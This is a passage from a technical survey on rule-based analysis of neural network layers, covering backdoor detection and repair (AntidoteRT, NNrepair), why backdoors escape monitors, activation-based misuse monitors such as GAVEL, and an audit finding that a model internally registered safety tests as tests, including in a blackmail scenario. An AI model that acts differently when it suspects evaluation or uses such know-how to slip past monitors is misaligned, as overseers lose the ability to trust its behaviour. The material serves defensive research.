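Activation clustering searches the training data for poison, whereas AntidoteRT (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses Prophecy's rules to look for poisoned inputs while the network is running. It assumes that the defender has a test set in which a few images carry the attacker's trigger but have the right labels, and that the defender does not know what the trigger is or which class it makes the network predict.

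The method labels each image by the network's prediction and whether it is correct, for example "correctly 7" or "wrongly 7". It then grows a decision tree that predicts these labels from the neuron values in the last dense layer before the output. A poisoned network is accurate on ordinary images, so most of its errors come from the trigger. If the error rule with the highest support is for "wrongly 7", the attacker's target is probably 7. The monitor then treats any new image that meets a rule for "wrongly 7" as poisoned.

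To repair a flagged image, AntidoteRT first looks for the trigger. It averages the heat maps of the known images that meet the rule and subtracts the average heat map of correctly classified images. The pixels that stand out should belong to the trigger. The tool blacks them out in the flagged image and runs the network again.

The researchers compared it with two other defences. STRIP perturbs an image and flags it as possibly containing a trigger if the prediction hardly changes. NeuralCleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger from the network, though in the version shown here the researchers gave it the real one. The trigger was a small white square in the bottom right corner. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images that the tool detected, followed by the share that the network classified correctly after repair.

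| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntidoteRT, 25% of the available poisoned examples | 86.48% / 85.76% | 83.14% / 62.25% | 95.43% / 93.54% |
| AntidoteRT, 1% of them | 54.24% / 30.99% | 75.79% / 47.81% | 91.79% / 70.64% |
| STRIP | 54.31% / no repair | 89.10% / no repair | 0% / no repair |
| NeuralCleanse, given the trigger | 83.35% / 90.29% | 53.46% / 18.96% | 86.49% / 16.87% |

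With the larger set of examples, AntidoteRT wrongly flagged fewer than 2 percent of clean images on each dataset. Its results were also steadier than those of STRIP and NeuralCleanse, but those two methods don't need any poisoned examples, while AntidoteRT does. On MNIST, 1 percent meant 50 poisoned images and 25 percent meant 1,250, and a defender who has found 1,250 poisoned images already knows a lot about the attack.

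A harder attack gave each poisoned image the look of a sunset, so there was no patch to black out. AntidoteRT still detected 88.26 percent of the poisoned CIFAR-10 images, but blacking out pixels repaired only 4.6 percent. Usman and colleagues then tried to guess the true class from neuron activations. They trained another decision tree with each poisoned image under its true label, so that a rule for "cat" could cover both ordinary cats and cats at sunset. Each flagged image got the class of the highest-support rule it satisfied, or a random class other than the attacker's target if it satisfied none. This gave the right class for about 20 percent of the poisoned images, compared with about 11 percent for random guessing among the nine non-target classes. The activations therefore carried some information about the true class, but far too little to rely on.

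### Testing and repair

In 2023 Gopinath and colleagues, who also developed AntidoteRT, used rules to judge how diverse a test set is and how well it reveals defects. Programmers often measure how much of a program their tests run, since an error in a line that no test reaches goes unnoticed. Rules allow a similar measure for networks. If 1,000 test images of a 5 all meet the same two rules, they probably test less of the network's behaviour than 1,000 images that meet thirty between them.

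Another suggested use of the rules is to label new test images automatically, but this is risky because the labels then come from the network under test. With the MNIST rule for digit 2, for example, about one label in 19 would be wrong. If the network made the same mistake, the test would count its answer as correct.

NNrepair, a 2021 tool from largely the same group, changes a network's weights to correct its errors. When it changes the last layer, the goal is for the right class to get the highest score. The correct outputs for neurons in an earlier layer aren't known, so NNrepair uses rules for correct predictions to specify what those neurons should output. It identifies suspicious neurons and incoming weights, adds an unknown correction to them, and runs the network on both examples it gets right and examples it gets wrong to work out how the neurons depend on the corrections. A solver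 then looks for corrections that satisfy the resulting constraints.

Suppose the input (4, 3) to the toy network belongs to class 1. The network predicts class 2, with a = 1 and b = 7. The rule "c on, d off" guarantees class 1, so the repair should make this input satisfy it. Raising the b-to-c weight from −0.2 to −0.07 gives c = 0.5 − 0.49 = 0.01, which turns c on. But d is still 0.2, so the prediction remains class 2. Lowering the b-to-d weight from 0.1 to 0.07 as well turns d off, and the network then predicts class 1.

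The example also shows two dangers of repair. First, a repair can invalidate rules that were proved earlier. In the original network, "c on" guaranteed class 1, but after the first change alone it no longer does. Second, a repair can cause errors on other inputs. Here, (7, 5) also moves from class 2 to class 1, which is a new error if class 2 was right. Including examples that the network already classifies correctly reduces the risk of new errors, but only for inputs similar to those examples.

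### Answering early

Rules can also replace part of the network. The shortcuts described earlier do this by returning an answer as soon as an input meets a rule at an intermediate layer. Gopinath and colleagues called this distillation, although the term usually means training a small network to imitate a large one, and here the large network is still used for inputs that meet no rule.

If every rule were proved, the shortcuts could not change any prediction. With the researchers' unproved rules, the shortcuts cut running time on MNIST by 22 percent but raised errors from 57 to 97 per 10,000 images. An auditor should therefore test the network together with its shortcuts, since the original network's accuracy no longer describes the system in use.

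### One group of errors, from discovery to action

The rule for misclassified MNIST images, which covers 54 training images, is a good starting point for an audit. An auditor could proceed as follows, with some details invented for illustration:

1. **Check the rule on other images.** Its held-out precision was 80 percent and its recall 30 percent. This would fit, for example, 15 flagged images, 12 of them errors, out of 40 errors in total. The rule has found a real weakness, but most errors lie elsewhere.
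2. **Check the labels.** Some of the 54 images may have the wrong label, in which case the dataset needs correcting and the network doesn't.
3. **Split the group.** The rule says only that the prediction is wrong, so the images may have little in common. Suppose that 20 of them are 1s that the network reads as 2s. The auditor can give these their own label and grow a new tree.
4. **Look for a shared feature.** Next to 1s that the network reads correctly, most of the 20 turn out to have a horizontal line at the base.
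5. **Test the explanation.** The auditor erases the line from the misread 1s and draws one under some of the others. If the predictions change in both directions, the line is very probably the cause. If they don't, the auditor has to look for another feature.
6. **Estimate the damage.** This depends on how often people write a 1 in this way where the network is in use, and on what happens when it misreads one.

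The developers can then collect more 1s with a line at the base and retrain the network. They can also draw training images from a box around a single misread 1, as in the 2019 example described earlier. Someone still has to look at these images, because the box determines only how the network classifies them, and some may no longer look like a 1 to a person.

Until the new network is ready, the system can send every image that meets the rule to a person for review. With a precision of 80 percent, four out of five of these checks would find an error, though 70 percent of all errors would still go unreviewed.

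The rule becomes useless after retraining because its thresholds refer to neurons whose weights have changed. The auditor should therefore keep the images and test each new version on them. It's best to leave some of the misread 1s out of retraining, because a network can learn the images it was trained on without learning to handle new ones. The test should also include ordinary 2s, since many have a line at the base and the retrained network might read them as 1s.

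### Errors that the rules miss

An audit like this requires labelled data that contain examples of the error. If none of the 1s in the dataset had a line at the base, no tree could learn a rule about such 1s. Pinconschi and colleagues note that monitors built from training data apply mainly to inputs that resemble those data.

An input unlike any in the data may satisfy no pure rule, in which case the monitor gives no verdict. Querying the trees directly makes this problem harder to notice but doesn't solve it, because every input reaches some leaf of every tree. Even an image of static gets votes, and the monitor may well tag the prediction "correct".

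A monitor for unfamiliar patterns could catch some of these inputs, but it misses errors whose patterns are familiar. On MNIST, 37 of the 119 misclassified images had exactly the same on/off pattern as some correctly classified training image of the predicted class, so no setting of γ could have caught them.

Backdoors can escape both kinds of monitor. The poisoned MNIST network in the AntidoteRT study classified 98.95 percent of clean images correctly, so a test set without the trigger would show little sign of the attack and provide no examples to learn a rule from. A pattern monitor built from the poisoned training data would not help much either. Images with the trigger have the attacker's label in those data, and the network has learned to predict that label. Its prediction would therefore count as correct, and the monitor would store the trigger's pattern as normal.

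## Layer properties in transformers and large models

Language models and many recent image models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as words, parts of words or patches of an image, and keeps one list of numbers, or vector, for each token. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write a layer's effect on a token's vector as a sum:

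new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Attention brings in information from other tokens. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a feed-forward network that processes each token's vector separately. Researchers usually call its hidden units the transformer's neurons.

In a plain feed-forward network, two inputs with identical activations at one layer always get identical outputs. This is not true of a transformer, because a layer's neurons only add to vectors that continue to later layers. A proof that skips the earlier layers would have to put conditions on the complete vectors of all tokens, not just on the neurons.

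### Neurons without an off state

Many current language models replace the ReLU with a smooth function, SiLU(x) = x / (1 + e^(−x)), which is zero only when x is zero and slightly negative when x is negative. Each neuron in these models computes two weighted sums, called gate and up, and outputs SiLU(gate) × up.

If the gate is 4 and up is −3, the output is about −11.8. If the gate is −4 and up is −3, the output is about 0.2. Under the usual definition, the neuron would be off in the first case and on in the second, although the first output is more than 50 times as large in magnitude.

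Thresholds avoid this problem, and recent work suggests where to put them. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model with 35 billion parameters, have most of their influence when their output is above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. Removing the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the part of the model they studied raised its prediction error by only 2.9 percent. A rule for such a model could therefore treat each neuron as strongly positive, strongly negative or neither.

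The convex regions in the 2019 paper require the network to be linear once the on/off states are fixed. Transformers don't meet this condition, because SiLU is curved and attention multiplies activations by weights that depend on the input. Arora and colleagues get a linear approximation by fixing the nonlinear terms at their values for one input. This helps trace a single prediction, but it doesn't describe any region of inputs exactly. A threshold rule still defines a group of inputs, but that group may not be a union of convex pieces.

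Size would be an obstacle even without the curves. The vision transformers in the 2025 verification contest had about 70,000 parameters, and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has half a million times as many.

### Which token, and which output?

A transformer produces one vector per token at each layer, so longer inputs produce more vectors, but a decision tree needs the same number of values for every input. An engineer can take the last token's vector, average over all tokens, or record whether a condition holds at any token, and each choice groups the inputs differently. If a neuron outputs 10 at one relevant token of a 500-token page and 0 at the rest, its average is 0.02, which is easy to miss. The last token's vector is useful only if attention has already moved the relevant information there.

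Postconditions are also harder to write. One about a single word, such as "the next word is *are*", is as precise as "the predicted class is 5". But an auditor is more likely to care whether a long answer helps someone run a scam. Only a person or another model can judge that, so a verifier has no formula to check.

### Features spread over many neurons

Prophecy's trees test one neuron at a time, which works poorly if a feature shifts many neurons slightly. Suppose a feature raises each of 100 neurons by 0.3 standard deviations, the neurons otherwise vary independently, and half of the inputs have the feature. The best threshold on any one neuron then classifies about 56 percent of inputs correctly. A threshold on the sum of all 100 gets about 93 percent right.

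A linear probe is a condition of this second kind. In the simplest version, a researcher averages the activations for many texts about cats. The average defines a direction, and the probe measures how far a new activation vector points that way. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* explains this version with an imaginary three-neuron model. A probe can also express a sloping boundary such as "b is less than 2.5a" in the toy network, but it lacks the short list of neurons that makes a rule look readable.

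Another approach uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Most features are exactly zero for any given token, which restores a natural on/off status. The reconstruction is imperfect, so a rule about SAE features describes an approximation of the model. Arora and colleagues also note that methods trained on labelled examples often outperform SAEs in applications. A probe is therefore the baseline that any rule over SAE features should beat.

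Researchers disagree about how badly neurons mix features. Arora and colleagues looked for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The athlete that the managers like does". About 200 neurons were enough, counting a neuron separately at each token position. With the other neurons held at their average values, the model preferred the right verb form almost as strongly as before. SAE features did no better. The researchers needed about 100 times as many values when they used the MLP's outputs, which mix the neurons' contributions together. So a rule's length may depend heavily on which of a layer's numbers it uses.

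In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposed, as a working hypothesis, that networks do not pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. In a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. He estimated that nearly 90 percent of these sides have one main function and that 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

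Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he also worries a neuron's role may depend on which other neurons fire with it. This matters for layer properties because their conditions combine several neurons. Even if every neuron in a rule has a good label, the labels together may not describe the group.

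Larger models may also need longer rules. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), inneratom-ai tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each had to keep per token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number kept rose about twentyfold.

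### Prophecy on CLIP

Learning threshold rules and testing them on held-out data does not require the geometry that transformers lack. In 2025 Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a large version of CLIP, a model that compares images with captions. They wanted to find rules for when CLIP is right and when it is wrong. They used 5,173 photographs of cars and trucks, which CLIP classified with 98.12 percent accuracy by choosing the closer caption.

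The experiment used 400 correctly classified images and 97 misclassified ones. CLIP divides each image into 256 patches and adds one extra token. Each of these 257 tokens has a vector of 1,024 numbers, which makes 263,168 values per image at the chosen layer. The values came from a normalisation step just before the MLP, not from the MLP's neurons. Collecting them took 262 seconds and extracting the rules took 81 seconds, so size did not make this part of the method impractical.

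The paper does not state how many images it held out, but the split can be calculated from its percentages. The rule for correct answers covers 277 training images with a recall of 92.33 percent, which implies 300 correct training images. The rule for errors covers 21 training images with a recall of 43.75 percent, which implies 48 misclassified training images. That leaves 100 correct and 49 misclassified images for testing. The counts and base rates in the next table are also calculated from the published figures.

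| Rule | Held-out images that meet it | Of these, rule is right | Precision | Base rate in the held-out images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP is correct | 103 | 69 | 66.99% | 67.1% |
| CLIP is wrong | 11 | 4 | 36.36% | 32.9% |

The rule for correct answers is no better than assuming that CLIP is always right. CLIP was right on 31 of the 46 images that did not meet the rule (67.4 percent), slightly more often than on those that did. The rule for errors found 4 errors in 11 images, while 11 images picked at random would contain 3.6 on average.

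These results show no sign of a difference between images that meet the first rule and images that don't, although the test was small and could have missed a true difference of about 16 percentage points. They don't support Gopinath and colleagues' claim that the rules "show potential" for capturing the logic behind the model's behaviour.

The error rule's slight edge would be of little use in practice. On the held-out images, the rule flagged 8 percent of errors and 7 percent of correct answers. But the experiment included all of CLIP's errors and only 400 of its 5,076 correct answers, so errors were far more common than in the full collection. At the same rates, only about 2 in 100 images flagged in the full collection would be errors.

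The likely cause is the number of values, about 756 for every training image. If a small group of images deep in the tree has five classified correctly and five wrongly, a value unrelated to correctness has a 2 in 252 chance of separating them perfectly. With 263,168 values to choose from, about 2,100 would do so by luck.

The positions of the chosen values fit this explanation. If the researchers concatenated the vectors in the usual order, the first 1,024 values belong to the extra token, which CLIP later uses to form its summary of the whole image. Neither rule uses any of these values, and both begin with a single value from a patch near the centre of the image, which may show a door in one photograph and a wheel in another.

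A second experiment labeled each image by whether it showed a car or a truck and whether CLIP classified it correctly, giving four labels. The rules' precision initially looks much higher than the base rate. Of the 44 held-out images that matched the rule for correctly classified cars, 26 (59 percent) were correctly classified cars, compared with 34 percent of the whole held-out set. The rule for correctly classified trucks was right for 27 of the 46 images it matched.

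But both car rules begin by requiring value 396 to be at most −2.909, and both truck rules require it to be higher. In the usual order, this value belongs to the extra token. It apparently helps to tell cars from trucks, as one would expect of some values inside CLIP. That alone could explain the precision. A perfect car detector with no information about CLIP's errors would have been right for 50 of 71 images, or 70 percent. The two rules for errors were right for 1 of 5 and 3 of 7 images, which are too few to support a conclusion.

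A more convincing test would use many more than the 97 errors available here, and would average the patches or restrict the tree to the extra token. It should also compare the rules with CLIP's margin between the two captions, since a narrow margin is an obvious warning sign that requires no access to the inner layers.

### Rules that people write

Another way to avoid chance patterns is to let people choose the conditions. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a monitor for language models around 23 "cognitive elements", such as making a threat, building trust or discussing payment tools. For each element, they collected several hundred short texts, had the model revise them with that element in mind, and recorded its activations. They then trained a small network on these activations to detect the elements as the model produces each token.

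The rules combine elements with "and" and "or". For example, the rule for phishing requires the model to be creating content and at least one of three other elements to be present: telling someone to click or enter something, telling them to provide something, or personal information. In most experiments, an element counted if it had appeared anywhere in the conversation, which solves the problem of varying length.

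The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse on the model Mistral-7B. For each, they used 100 conversations that showed the misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misuse caught and the share of harmless conversations let through. The table gives averages over the nine kinds.

| Monitor | What it examines | Balanced accuracy | Harmless conversations flagged |
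|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | Elements detected in activations, combined by rules | 0.96 | Under 1% |
| Plain classifier | Activations, one category per kind of misuse | 0.92 | 7% |
| Llama Guard 4 | The text | 0.93 | 3% |

The important comparison is with the plain classifier, which also uses activations but has no elements or rules. Much of its disadvantage came from false alarms in the phishing (35 percent) and election propaganda (12 percent) categories. It was better than GAVEL at detecting database attacks, with a balanced accuracy of 0.97 against 0.94. So the rules helped on average, mainly by excluding harmless conversations on similar subjects.

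When told what to look for, GPT-4 did as well as GAVEL at detecting plainly worded misuse. For those conversations, at least, using the activations was no more accurate than reading what the model wrote.

GPT-4.1 generated both the test conversations and the detector's training texts, so the two may share a style that real users lack. GAVEL flagged 0.8 percent of ordinary conversations in one public collection and 8.8 percent in another. Some rules are broad. The election propaganda rule requires only that the model is creating content and that the subject is electoral politics, so a neutral guide to voting would seem to satisfy it.

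GAVEL's rules are easier to reuse than Prophecy's because they name concepts instead of particular neurons. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same rules and example texts for four different models, training a new detector for each. But GAVEL's rules lack Prophecy's guarantee, because the detector can miss an element or report one that isn't there, and no proof connects the rule to what the model writes.

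### Groups by feature and by cluster

SAE features can also group inputs without anyone writing a rule. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool for examining text classifiers. When a user selects a feature, the tool shows the texts that activate it and a table of their true and predicted classes. In a classifier that sorts news articles by topic, one feature responds to sports statistics. An auditor could use the texts that activate this feature to check whether the model mistakes business stories full of figures for sports reports.

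This group is close to a layer property with the single condition "this feature is on". However, the user looks up the outputs afterwards instead of requiring a particular output in advance, so the group can contain both correct answers and errors. To test whether the feature adds anything, an auditor could compare its group with the results of a keyword search for scores and team names. If errors are just as concentrated in the search results, the simpler keyword search would be enough.

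Researchers have also used clusters of activations to try to improve the Jacobian lens, an Anthropic tool that reads out concepts a language model represents at its intermediate layers. The lens is built by measuring how small changes in activations affect later computation and averaging the results over many tokens, but some tokens give noisy measurements that spoil the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026, *Circuits Updates*) therefore cluster the activations at each layer, make a separate measurement for each cluster, and learn how much weight to give each one. In practice, the weights mostly serve to discard the bad clusters. They report that the new lens finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions, though they describe the work as preliminary. The clusters don't need to correspond to recognisable concepts, because nobody has to interpret them.

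### Current practice in the laboratories

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both moved away from trying to explain their models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it can work on directly and measure. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic, towards research likely to help with safety within 18 months.

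Reading a model's written reasoning may catch fewer problems in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. If the reasoning leaves no trace in the text, a monitor has to use the activations. Lindsey therefore sees a more urgent need to improve, evaluate and deploy activation monitors.

One way to read activations, developed at Anthropic, is to translate them into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation vector into text, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher the reward. The text therefore has to carry information about the activation,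 but the training doesn't explicitly reward it for being true or readable. The researchers still found that the texts became more informative as training went on.

They used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, partly to find out whether the model represented its safety tests as tests. This sorts conversations by internal state, with the model's written reasoning as a simple baseline. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, in 10 of 16 evaluations the translations indicated awareness of a test in more than 5 percent of cases. In most of the evaluations, the written reasoning almost never mentioned a test. In a scenario that let the model attempt blackmail, one translation included the phrase "safety evaluation context", while the written reasoning contained only an ethical argument for refusing.

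The two methods give different results, but the gap between them doesn't measure how often the translations are right. Researchers could count exceptions to the MNIST rules because every image had a label, but no label records whether a model has internally registered a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies in other ways, such as by varying the prompts. They also tried the method on a model trained to misbehave, where the right answer was known, and automated auditors with access to the translations did better than those without.
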